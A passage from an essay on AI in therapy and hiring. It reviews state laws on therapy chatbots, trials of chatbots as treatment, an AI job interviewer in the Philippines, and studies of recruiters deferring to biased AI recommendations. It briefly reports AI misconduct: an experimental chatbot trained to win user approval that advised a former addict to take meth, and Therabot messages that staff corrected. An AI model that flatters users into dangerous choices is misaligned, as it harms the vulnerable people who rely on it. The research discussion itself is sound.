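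A therapist who assigned Limbic Care, the app that takes patients through exercises between sessions, would probably also break the rule on direct interaction. But the Act exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), an announcement by the regulator, IDFPR, quotes Representative Bob Morgan's assurance that residents will keep their relaxation and calming apps. So the client could perhaps download a similar app himself, with no therapist to notice if it gave him bad advice. It is unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as self-help material.

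### How the other states differ

Utah and Nevada had laws in force slightly earlier than Illinois, but Illinois was the first to adopt the strict model. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, compares six states:

| State | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Allows mental-health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI; companies may not sell what users type |
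| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not present AI as a therapist or doctor, or offer AI programmed to give professional mental health care; clinicians may not use AI in direct care |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy, with limits on their own use of AI |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Almost the same as Illinois |
| Vermont | Passed June 2026 | Nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it |
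| Tennessee | July 2026 | Nobody may advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional |

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) adds Colorado and Maine but leaves out Utah, which brings the total to eight states by November 2026.

Some of these laws restrict chatbot therapy without banning it. A company selling a chatbot that treats depression without a therapist could operate in Utah as long as the chatbot identified itself as AI before use, after a week's absence and whenever a user asked. Tennessee's law would mainly limit how the company advertised it. In Nevada and Illinois, the company probably could not offer the chatbot. The maximum fines range from $2,500 per violation in Utah to $15,000 in Nevada, and according to Moen, Tennessee also lets individuals sue.

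Many people in distress talk to chatbots that are not sold as therapy. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a character called "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening". A separate group of laws covers "companion" chatbots, which hold continuing conversations with users. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed such laws by September 2026, though nine of the laws take effect only in 2027. The laws focus on telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors and responding to crises, and also restrict false claims about licensed services.

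### The California veto

California nearly joined the stricter states. Senator Steve Padilla's bill, SB 903, passed the Senate by 40 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Both votes exceeded the two thirds of each house needed to override a veto, but the legislature rarely overrides one.

GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text, which borrowed the Illinois Act's title and much of its structure but was more permissive. The bill would have allowed AI to detect emotions, make therapeutic decisions or screen patients if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result, and it would have allowed patients to consent aloud. A chatbot could have conducted therapeutic conversations without that review if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it for the purpose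 and it met federal privacy rules. The bill would also have made employers responsible for AI tools they required their therapists to use.

According to *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Medical Association and California Hospital Association still opposed the bill in June unless legislators amended it further, though they welcomed earlier changes and stressed AI's potential in health care. The legislature amended it twice more before the final votes. Much of the bill regulated how licensed professionals and their employers use AI, so the veto is not a judgement that chatbots can replace therapists.

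### Two trials of chatbots as the treatment

If therapy needs a human, people who talk only to a chatbot should not get much better. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, using Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list.

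| Average fall in symptom score after four weeks | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Anxiety | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Eating-disorder concerns | 9.8 | 1.7 |

Each row uses a different scale and includes only participants with that problem. The advantage persisted at eight weeks, and the effect sizes were between about 0.6 and 0.9, which is large for a treatment of this kind. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who know they aren't being treated yet may be disappointed or put off looking for other help, and either would make the chatbot look better. In the small London trial of the app Wysa, patients improved equally with and without it.

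Therabot's users also reported a therapeutic alliance about as strong as patients in ordinary outpatient therapy report with human therapists. Heinz and colleagues took the human figures from earlier studies, so this is not a randomised comparison. The answers are also hard to interpret because the questionnaire was designed for human therapists. One question is whether the patient believes that the therapist likes them. Someone who answers yes about Therabot may be mistaken, or may simply mean that it was pleasant to talk to. High scores therefore show that people can feel a bond with a chatbot, but not whether their trust in it is well placed.

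Therabot's users had no therapist, but staff monitored their conversations and stepped in 28 times. They did so 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate messages from Therabot, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four users. At that rate, a service with 100,000 users would need more than 26,000 interventions. Therabot ran on language models much weaker than today's, so corrections might now be rarer, but some users would still have suicidal thoughts. Because staff supervised the chatbot, the trial's results may not carry over to an app that nobody monitors.

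A larger trial in Israel compared a chatbot with human-led therapy. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to twelve weeks with a conversational AI, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. The AI group's anxiety fell by 2.17 points more than the therapy group's on a 21-point scale, and by 2.15 points more than the waiting list's.

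The two figures are almost identical, which means that group therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting. So although the AI did better than human therapists on anxiety, it was compared with a treatment that didn't work on that measure in this trial. Group therapy did seem to help with well-being, where the AI group scored 5.7 points out of 100 higher than the therapy group and 9.2 higher than the waiting list. For depression, the AI group improved by two points more than the waiting list, and Shoshani and colleagues do not report an advantage over group therapy. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

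Students who felt a stronger alliance with the AI used it more and improved more. If alliance causes improvement, the AI supplied at least some of what makes the relationship with a therapist useful. But the students may have warmed to the AI because they were feeling better, as can also happen with human therapists. Anyone who cites the link between alliance and recovery as proof that the human relationship heals patients has to explain why a similar link appears with software.

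The two trials are fairly good evidence that a chatbot can help some people with moderate problems, enough to refute the claim that *all* effective treatment needs a human in the conversation. Neither trial compared a chatbot with individual therapy from a good therapist, and they don't establish that a chatbot can replace a therapist for someone with severe depression or a history of trauma.

### Sessions that clinicians rated above human therapy

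In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Rollwage and colleagues directly compared the skill of chatbots and individual therapists, but did not compare recovery. In live text conversations, 227 participants each talked to an ordinary language model, the same kind of model with software that Limbic had added to guide its clinical reasoning, or one of six licensed therapists trained in cognitive behavioural therapy. Twenty-two expert clinicians, who were not told who had conducted each session, then scored anonymised transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. The scale covers skills such as structuring the session and helping the client examine a belief.

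The models with Limbic's software scored higher than the therapists on every dimension, including empathy and avoiding harm. They also scored 43 per cent higher than the same kinds of model without the software, so the result does not apply to someone who asks a general chatbot for therapy. The participants rated the AI and the human therapists about equally. The experts may therefore have preferred the AI partly because of how its replies read on the page, much as onlookers in the experiments on empathetic messages often rated AI generously.

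The text format also put the human therapists at a disadvantage. Therapists normally hear a client's voice and can use silence, and few have trained to work by typing, whereas an AI can write a careful paragraph in seconds. The sample was also small, with only six therapists, so one or two weak ones could lower the average considerably. Limbic, which sells the system, ran the study. The blind ratings offer some protection against bias, but the company still chose the text format.

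A higher score on the scale is weak evidence that patients will recover better. In 2010 the psychologist Christian Webb and colleagues pooled studies of therapists' rated competence and their patients' outcomes, and found a correlation of only 0.07, which they could not distinguish from zero. Most of the therapists in such studies are reasonably competent, so the finding doesn't mean that incompetence is harmless.

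Rollwage and colleagues did look at recovery, in records from 8,920 people who used Limbic's app outside the experiment. The recovery rate was 52 per cent among those with the most exposure to the clinical software and 33 per cent among those with less. But the researchers did not assign exposure at random. The software did more during structured therapeutic sessions than in open conversation, so the people with high exposure were probably those who did more of the structured sessions. Some were also NHS patients who were seeing a human therapist. The 52 per cent is therefore not a recovery rate for AI therapy alone, and there is no matching figure for the six therapists.

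### The case for the laws

Supporters of the laws worry most about what happens in a crisis. A work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a division of the American Psychological Association, published *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* in September 2026. The report points out that when a patient is in danger, a clinician may have to contact the emergency services, complete the forms that state law requires and protect confidentiality at the same time. A chatbot can give the patient a telephone number, but it cannot do all of this. The 15 safety interventions in the Therabot trial, where staff were watching for trouble, support the point.

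Chatbots can also do harm by being agreeable. IDFPR cites one that advised a fictional former addict to take "a small hit of meth to get through this week". Researchers had trained this chatbot to win its users' approval as part of an experiment, so its advice is weak evidence of how a typical chatbot behaves, but it does illustrate what could happen if companies train therapy apps to keep people coming back.

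A licence gives patients someone to hold responsible. A therapist who gives dangerous advice can lose her licence and her livelihood, but a chatbot has no licence to lose. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy emphasises this, writing that even a model with a full transcript of the therapy has "nothing at stake in what happens next". This resembles the second premise of the argument for empathetic deciders. But a state could also give the company something to lose, by licensing it and withdrawing the licence if its product harms people. The argument therefore shows that somebody must answer for the treatment, but not that this person must also conduct it.

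The Society's work group holds that AI should augment therapists and never replace them. It sensibly advises psychologists who use AI to form their own view of a case before consulting a model, check its output and review any notes it drafts. The work group cites a randomised trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed subtly wrong AI recommendations, and concludes that awareness of the danger is not enough. It adds that a psychologist will not notice an omission if she doesn't know what should have been there. The guidance is not official policy of the American Psychological Association.

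The work group's case against replacing therapists is partly empirical. It claims that AI handles crises badly and lacks a robust ability to attribute beliefs and feelings to others. Better systems could overturn both claims, and the experiments on cognitive empathy already cast doubt on the second. But the work group also writes that its reason is "not that the technology is immature". It thinks that psychotherapy depends on capacities that are part of being human, and that treating a patient as a pattern to classify is morally deficient. No trial could refute this view, but a patient who recovers with a chatbot might still reasonably ask why someone else's idea of dignity should have kept her from using it.

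### The case against the laws

Many people who would like a therapist can't get one. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release in support of SB 903, says that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. It presents the shortage as the reason people turn to unsafe chatbots. Opponents of the bill can use the same figure to argue that many of these people would otherwise get no treatment, and that a waiting list was therefore the right comparison for Therabot in their case.

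Banning AI therapy does not increase the number of therapists or stop people from confiding in general-purpose chatbots. One in five adolescents already use such chatbots for mental health reasons, according to a study that the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites. A ban could leave people less safe if it removes a product with trial evidence and a crisis team while they go on using one with neither. Nobody yet seems to have measured whether this has happened in Illinois, and it depends on whether the people who lose a specialised app see a therapist, use ChatGPT or stop seeking help.

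The professions also gain from the ban. IDFPR lists protecting the jobs of the state's therapists among the law's benefits, and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers helped produce the law. Therapists may still be right about the dangers of chatbots, but patients on a waiting list have different interests from therapists with full practices.

The weight given to the shortage should depend on the patient. A student with mild anxiety risks little by trying a chatbot for a month, and the Israeli results suggest that she may benefit. A man who is thinking about suicide risks much more if no person is monitoring him. A law could distinguish between them by requiring evidence for each use and people on call for emergencies, and SB 903's exception for FDA-cleared tools was a step in that direction. The Illinois Act has no such exception, so even if a company's chatbot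 proved better than human therapists at treating mild anxiety, the company could not offer that treatment there without a therapist unless the legislature changed the law.

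## An AI interviewer with human recruiters making the decision

Illinois lets only humans conduct therapeutic conversations but allows AI to draft a treatment plan. In 2025 a recruitment firm in the Philippines tried roughly the reverse, with an AI interviewing job applicants and human recruiters deciding whom to hire. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) compares the results with those of ordinary interviews, using about 70,000 real applications.

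The firm, PSG Global Solutions, recruits customer-service staff for large American and European companies. The jobs pay roughly $280 to $435 a month. Call centres lose staff so quickly that the firm recruits constantly, and it invites almost all applicants to an interview.

### How the experiment worked

Jabarian and Henkel randomly divided 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. They assigned 40,103 to an AI voice agent called Anna and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the applicant choose in the other 13,396. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and left room for follow-up questions. It started with practical topics such as the applicant's commute and willingness to work shifts. Each of Anna's calls began with a statement that the interviewer was an AI and that a human would make the decision.

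Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores, and made an offer if the applicant seemed good enough. This was the mildest form of decision support, because Anna only conducted the interview and the recruiter judged it.

Human interviewers judged the applicants they had spoken to, but the recruiters who judged Anna's applicants had not taken part in the interviews. The experiment had no group in which one human held the interview and another made the decision. Some of the effect could therefore come from separating the two jobs rather than from using an AI interviewer.

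### More offers and more people starting work

The firm's recruiters did not expect much of Anna. When the firm asked them to guess the results, 61 per cent predicted worse interviews and 48 per cent predicted that fewer recruits would stay. They were wrong:

| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
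| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

All three differences are statistically significant. For every thousand applicants, Anna's interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more people still in the job a month later.

The gain in the bottom row arose because the AI interviews led to more job offers and a larger share of the people who accepted an offer started work (73 per cent against 69 per cent). Of those who started, about 82 per cent in both groups were still there after a month. This is a good result for the firm, because recruiters who had simply become more lenient would probably have hired people who left sooner. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the hired workers did not fall, although *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, calls the productivity result narrower than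 the others.

A month is a short time, even in a call centre. The firm also had steady vacancies, so recruiters could make an offer to anyone who met their standard. If two hundred people apply for one office job, better interviews may change who gets the offer, but they can't increase the number of offers.

PSG supplied the data and had no say in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with the firm after the study ended.

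### Why the AI interviews did better

Jabarian and Henkel think Anna collected more relevant information. They analysed 34,109 transcripts and found that half of Anna's interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Anna's interviews also had more exchanges, which in the human interviews was associated with a higher chance of an offer. In the revised paper they call the mechanism "controlled variance". When dozens of recruiters each interview in their own way, some of the differences between applicants' files come from the interviewers. A single AI interviewer removes much of this noise while still adapting its questions to the applicant.

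This is plausible, but the transcripts can't prove it because the researchers did not randomise how many topics an interview covered. They also point to another possible explanation. Human recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the office, while Anna ended only about 7 per cent this way. Ending an interview for this reason effectively rejects the applicant. Anna's applicants more often completed the interview, leaving a full record for recruiters to consider, and if some of them turned out to be employable, that alone would produce more offers.

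Recruiters scored Anna's interviews slightly higher than their own but gave those scores less weight when deciding whether to make an offer. A one-standard-deviation rise in the interview score went with a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of an offer when recruiters had held the interview themselves, and a rise of about 7 points when Anna had. Recruiters also gave the language test more weight after Anna's interviews. This shift was largest among those who considered interviews more important than tests. People seem to put less trust in a conversation they were not part of, even when they have a recording.

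The recruiters also took longer to decide after Anna's interviews. Among people hired by the remote route, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with Anna and 2.6 days with a human interviewer, a difference greater than the time Anna had saved in scheduling.

### What applicants prefer

Of the applicants who chose their interviewer, 78 per cent picked Anna. Most people in the experiments by Wenger and colleagues wanted a human to respond to their troubles, but call-centre applicants are not looking for sympathy. Convenience probably explains much of the preference for Anna, who could interview people at any hour, including straight after the invitation. Applicants with lower test scores were somewhat more likely to choose the AI. Anna also rang people who had not yet chosen and explained how AI interviews work before asking for their preference, which may have influenced some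 choices.

Applicants who answered a survey rated the two kinds of interview about equally fair and were about equally likely to recommend the firm. They found Anna less natural to talk to, but only 3.3 per cent of Anna's applicants felt the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0 per cent of those interviewed by a human. Only 14 per cent of the people invited completed the survey. About 5 per cent of Anna's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and those people may well have ignored the survey too.

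Applicants seem to mind much more when there is no interviewer at all. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned over 3,000 American applicants for technology jobs to different procedures. Asking applicants to record answers to set questions cut the share who continued by about 53 per cent. A live online interview with a human cut it by 20 per cent, though fewer than a hundred people were in that group. In a separate experiment, people thought the recorded interviews were less fair and assumed that the employer had invited more candidates to them. That assumption makes sense if effort is a signal, as Perry argues it is in empathy, because inviting someone to a recorded interview takes almost no effort, while an employer who gives an applicant half an hour of a manager's time is probably interested.

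The Philippine applicants also knew that a human would decide, and this may matter more to people than who asks the questions. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 American job seekers choose repeatedly between two imaginary hiring systems with randomly varied features. They were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human made the decision rather than the AI alone. Cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30 to 10 per cent had about the same effect.

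A right to have a human reconsider a rejection was worth 16 points, and no more when the system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people value such rights partly for their own sake. Participants liked a system in which the AI screens applicants first and a human decides about the rest almost as much as one in which the AI only makes suggestions. They may not have realized that under the first system, applicants whom the AI screens out never reach the human.

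### Interview reports for technical jobs

Call-centre hiring is close to ideal for an AI interviewer because the questions are predictable and the same interview takes place thousands of times. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. Attitudes may also differ between countries. Among the Philippine applicants surveyed, 47 per cent expected AI to affect them positively at work and 19 per cent negatively. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 poll in which about two thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

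The other large field test concerns junior programmers and engineers. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI interviewer built by the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the researchers work. The AI interviews each candidate for 30 to 40 minutes, then writes a report rating their skills. Recruiters can open the video and transcript but typically don't, so in practice the AI replaces both the interview and the first assessment.

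In the first experiment, 1,108 candidates for four kinds of job completed the AI interview. Recruiters saw the report and the CV for a random half of them, and only the CV for the rest. The recruiters drew up shortlists, and hiring managers who knew nothing about the experiment interviewed the finalists. The managers passed 46 per cent of the finalists chosen with the report, compared with 29 per cent of those chosen without it. There were only 140 finalists, so the true difference could be from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Also, a candidate who impresses a manager at interview may not do the job well.

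The report seems to help by checking what candidates write about themselves. In a second experiment, with applicants for a junior web-development job, the AI rated 21 per cent of those who completed the interview "Not Familiar" with a required skill they had listed on their CV. An independent developer reviewed 60 of the interviews and agreed with 96 per cent of the AI's classifications. An interviewer doesn't need much empathy to check a programmer's skills, because someone who claims to know JavaScript can either answer questions about it or not.

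Aka and colleagues expect smaller benefits for senior jobs. They used past data from micro1 to predict who would pass the final interview, and measured how often a model ranked a candidate who passed above one who failed. Adding the AI interview raised this rate from 62 to 79 per cent for junior candidates and from 78 to 86 per cent for others, whose CVs are already more informative.

The second experiment also shows how much of applicants' time the better information takes. The company invited about 25,500 applicants to an AI interview, and three quarters of them never completed it. The other 6,400 spent over 4,000 hours talking to the AI, while recruiters saved an estimated 78 hours. Finalists from this group again passed more often, by 20 points, but the result was not statistically significant when no-shows counted as failures. Only 35 people got as far as an interview with a human.

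### Talking to please an AI

Applicants may present themselves differently to an AI than to a human, and even a thorough interviewer can only record what they choose to show. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants, most of whom imagined or made an application of some kind. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical, and less guided by feeling and intuition, than people who expected a human. This was largely because they believed that AI looks for analytical traits.

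In one study, participants rated how analytically they approached tasks on a seven-point scale. They rated themselves higher when they expected a human assessor (5.60 on average) than when nobody was assessing them (5.42), and higher still when they expected an AI (5.85). Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer took everyone who scored above 6, 27 per cent of participants would be selected under AI assessment but not under human assessment. That probably overstates the practical effect, because people's answers vary a little from week to week anyway, and an employer with a fixed number of jobs would raise the threshold if everyone's scores went up.

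In another of the studies, which is closer to the arrangement in the Philippines, some participants learned that an AI would assess them first and a human would make the final decision. Their self-descriptions fell between those of the other two groups, so knowing that a human would decide reduced the effect but did not remove it. The effect may have been weaker still with Anna, because applicants knew that a human would both assess them and decide, but Jabarian and Henkel did not measure it.

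Suppose a woman applying for a customer-service job once spent an hour calming a furious caller. She thinks a machine won't care about this, so she talks about how she sorted complaints by type. However empathetic the recruiter who reads the transcript is, he can't tell whether she lacks patience with people or just didn't mention it. He could still compare applicants if they all made the same adjustment, but the effect was stronger among younger people. He could therefore end up comparing applicants' guesses about AI as much as their characters.

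University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* quotes de Bellis as saying that "we become what we believe AI wants to see" and lose our humanity in the process. An effect of a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale hardly supports that. The effect also seems fairly easy to counter, since it reversed when participants had to write down a reason why an algorithm might be able to assess emotions and intuition. An employer could tell applicants that they will be assessed for warmth and patience, as long as this is true. In the European Union, a human would generally have to assess those qualities, because the law there bans AI emotion recognition at work.

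### Which half to keep human

PSG automated the gathering of information and had humans combine it, which is the reverse of the English therapy trial and of what Meehl's findings support. PSG's recruiters varied considerably in how often they made offers, and those who made more offers after their own interviews also made more after Anna's, though some of them may have had better applicants. An employer who cared only about accuracy might have had more reason to automate the decision than the interview.

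The division also fits badly with the idea that empathy belongs in the encounter. If Halpern's point about doctors' questions also holds for interviews, PSG removed the human from the part where empathy is most useful. A recruiter who hears an applicant hesitate on the recording can't ask why without calling the applicant back.

The results still improved. Little empathy was probably lost, because the human recruiters had a checklist and a few minutes per applicant, and many of their questions were about shifts and commuting. At least for this kind of job, this counts against the fourth premise of the argument for human deciders, that a human in the loop supplies empathy. We can infer little from it about a care home choosing a night nurse, or an employer considering someone who has been ill for two years, where the most important fact may not be on any list of topics.

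Having a human make the decision is still worthwhile if applicants value it as much as Wang's participants did. But over 90 per cent of PSG's applicants received no offer, and an applicant who is rejected after talking only to a machine has no direct evidence that anyone listened. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants thought better of an organisation when a human manager reviewed an AI's rejection. A firm that uses an AI interviewer could use some of the time it saves to have a recruiter read the transcripts of borderline applicants, call them and ask questions the AI did not ask.

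## Recruiters who are shown AI recommendations

Anna, the AI interviewer in the Philippines, collected answers, and recruiters judged them. A lot of hiring software also recommends whom to pick. This counts as decision support because the recruiter can still choose someone else. But if she accepts every recommendation, her understanding of the applicants doesn't affect the result. So it matters how often recruiters depart from the AI's recommendation, and whether they are right when they do.

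### Following a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct an AI that favours one race. They recruited 528 people in the United States through an online panel. Participants screened CVs for 16 occupations, half of them well paid (such as construction manager) and half badly paid (such as housekeeper). In each round, they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Participants could tell this from the applicants' names and the student and heritage groups they belonged to. All were men. Other raters had judged these four work histories about equally good. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

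Every participant did a first round without AI, then three rounds with recommendations from a simulated AI that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on three real language models, which favoured White applicants about three quarters of the time when asked to rank similar CVs. Some participants saw the same bias reversed, in favour of non-White applicants. The severely biased AI recommended only White or only non-White applicants.

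| AI's recommendations | Chose mostly White applicants, well-paid jobs | Chose mostly White applicants, badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured non-White applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Only White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White applicants | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, or with balanced recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. With a moderately biased AI, their choices matched its bias so closely that Wilson and colleagues could not detect a difference. When the AI was severely biased, participants resisted the bias a little but still followed it in about nine rounds out of ten.

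The 90 per cent figure means that participants chose two White applicants and one other in 90 per cent of rounds. By that count, each White applicant had about a 95 per cent chance of an interview, and each of the others had about a 55 per cent chance. This is a large gap between equally qualified people, but the AI's recommendations did not lead participants to exclude the other applicants entirely.

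The participants also lost no money by following the AI, because they earned the same whatever they chose. If four applicants are equally good, letting a recommendation break the tie is quite sensible. The harm shows up only over many decisions, when the ties keep breaking the same way, and someone who sees a single shortlist can hardly notice that. Real recruiters often choose between near-equals too, so I would not dismiss the result as an artefact of the laboratory.

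Having a low opinion of the AI only partly protected people from its influence. Participants who said its recommendations were unimportant shifted their choices by just 4 percentage points when a severely biased AI followed the usual stereotype, recommending White applicants for well-paid jobs and others for badly paid ones. Others with this view shifted by 49 points when the AI was severely biased in the opposite direction. Perhaps they noticed only the familiar prejudice. This part of the analysis was exploratory.

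Some participants took an implicit-association test before the screening and others after it. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, to reveal whether they associate, for example, White faces with high status. Those who took it first chose Black or Hispanic applicants for well-paid jobs about 13 per cent more often. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) presents this as a 13 per cent drop in bias and suggests that companies could use such tests in training. The evidence is weaker than this implies, because the order of the tasks had a significant effect overall but none of the individual comparisons was significant, and test scores did not predict people's choices. If the test helped, it may simply have reminded participants to think about race.

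### Why a better AI can get less scrutiny

Wilson's participants were not recruiters and had no financial stake in their choices. For an older experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software job purely on the applicant's mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers.

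He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or almost always. He told them how accurate their AI was and let them practise with it on eight applications before the 32 that counted.

His prediction came from a simple model of incentives. Suppose a correct decision is worth a dollar to a recruiter, and reading a CV carefully takes effort she values at 20 cents. In the model, careful reading always reveals the right answer. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, following it blindly loses her an average of 25 cents per CV, so she reads. If it is wrong 15 per cent of the time, following it loses her only 15 cents, so she stops reading. She therefore makes no mistakes with the worse AI, but makes them in 15 per cent of cases with the better one. A perfect AI would also lead to no mistakes, because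 its recommendations would always be right. In the full model, the AI's recommendations are more certain for some applicants than others, and she reads only where there is enough doubt.

The recruiter is responding sensibly to what her employer pays her for. To get her to catch more errors, the employer would have to reward her more for catching them or make checking easier.

| AI | Decisions the recruiters got right | Seconds per application |
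|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 |
| Right 75% of the time | 75% | 30 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 |
| Almost always right | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, which fits the theory well. They did not open significantly more sections of the CV, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about what they had already seen.

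The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point difference between the two imperfect AIs on yes-or-no decisions could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point score that also took account of their confidence, but the difference was only just statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that Dell'Acqua described the two systems in different words as well as different numbers (one had performed "very well", the other "well"), so it is unclear which the recruiters were reacting to. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result on time.

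Recruiters with the high-quality AI did slightly better than recruiters with no AI, though not significantly so. Collins also quotes a popular book, Ethan Mollick's *Co-Intelligence*, as saying that they did worse.

The table also suggests that the recruiters were not asleep, despite the experiment's title. Recruiters who knew their AI was almost always right still got 15 per cent of decisions wrong, which they could only do by overruling it. Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI scored eleven points lower than it would have alone. They spent less time on each application but still overrode the AI, often mistakenly. More experienced recruiters gained more from the weaker AI and less from the near-perfect one, apparently because they were more willing to trust their own judgement with both.

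### What an override is supposed to add

Employers let recruiters override a recommendation because recruiters may have information that the software doesn't. An applicant for a call-centre job might mention at interview that her test score was low because she took the test on a bus. Her bus ride is like the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, looked for signs of such knowledge in the records of 15 firms. The firms hired people for simple service work similar to data entry or call-centre work, and had introduced an online test of skills, personality and reasoning. An algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red score. Managers saw the scores and could hire whomever they liked.

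Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25 per cent longer. This matters to employers because their typical recruit leaves after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. But managers often hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available, or a red one ahead of both. Hoffman and colleagues called these choices exceptions.

A manager might make an exception because she has learned something relevant, likes people who share her hobbies, or is overconfident about interviews. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time, or about a week less on a typical stay. If managers made exceptions only when they knew better, those who made more of them should instead have hired better workers.

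The firms did not assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so something else could explain the pattern. For example, a green applicant may have turned down the job, and the data do not record offers. Hoffman and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely. They also compared people hired as exceptions with higher-scoring applicants whom the manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that difference was uncertain.

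Where the researchers had figures for output per hour, they found no sign that exceptions raised it. This makes it less likely that the managers were choosing workers who would be more productive, even if they left sooner.

The managers may have known something useful, but it did not make up for their mistakes and preferences. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* rightly warns against concluding from such studies that less human discretion is always better. The jobs were simple, and the managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had less chance to learn from a bad choice. Someone hiring a colleague for a small laboratory may know much more about who would fit in.

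Knowledge that the AI lacks can help when its relevance is plain. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 online participants play hiring managers with advice from a language model. At first, the participants and the AI both had ratings of each applicant's education and experience. Then the participants alone also got a rating for "personality fit", which carried the most weight in the formula the researchers had used to decide who was a good hire. This extra rating raised accuracy by 18 percentage points among participants who got only a recommendation from the AI.

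The participants had advantages that Hoffman's managers lacked. The researchers gave them their private information as a number from 1 to 5, showed them ten past cases from which they could judge how much it mattered, and told them that the AI didn't have it. A manager who feels warmly towards an applicant after an interview has to work out for herself whether that feeling is evidence of anything. She may understand the applicant well and still overestimate how much this helps her predict who will stay in the job.

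People can defer too much or too little, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters arguably did both. I suspect people follow a recommendation when they have no strong view, and override it when they have met someone and formed an impression. Wilson's participants probably had no strong view after skimming five similar CVs. If my guess is right, recruiters are least likely to correct the AI when it is biased between applicants who look similar on paper, and most likely to override it after meeting a likeable applicant with a poor test score.

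### A shortlist that settles the matter first

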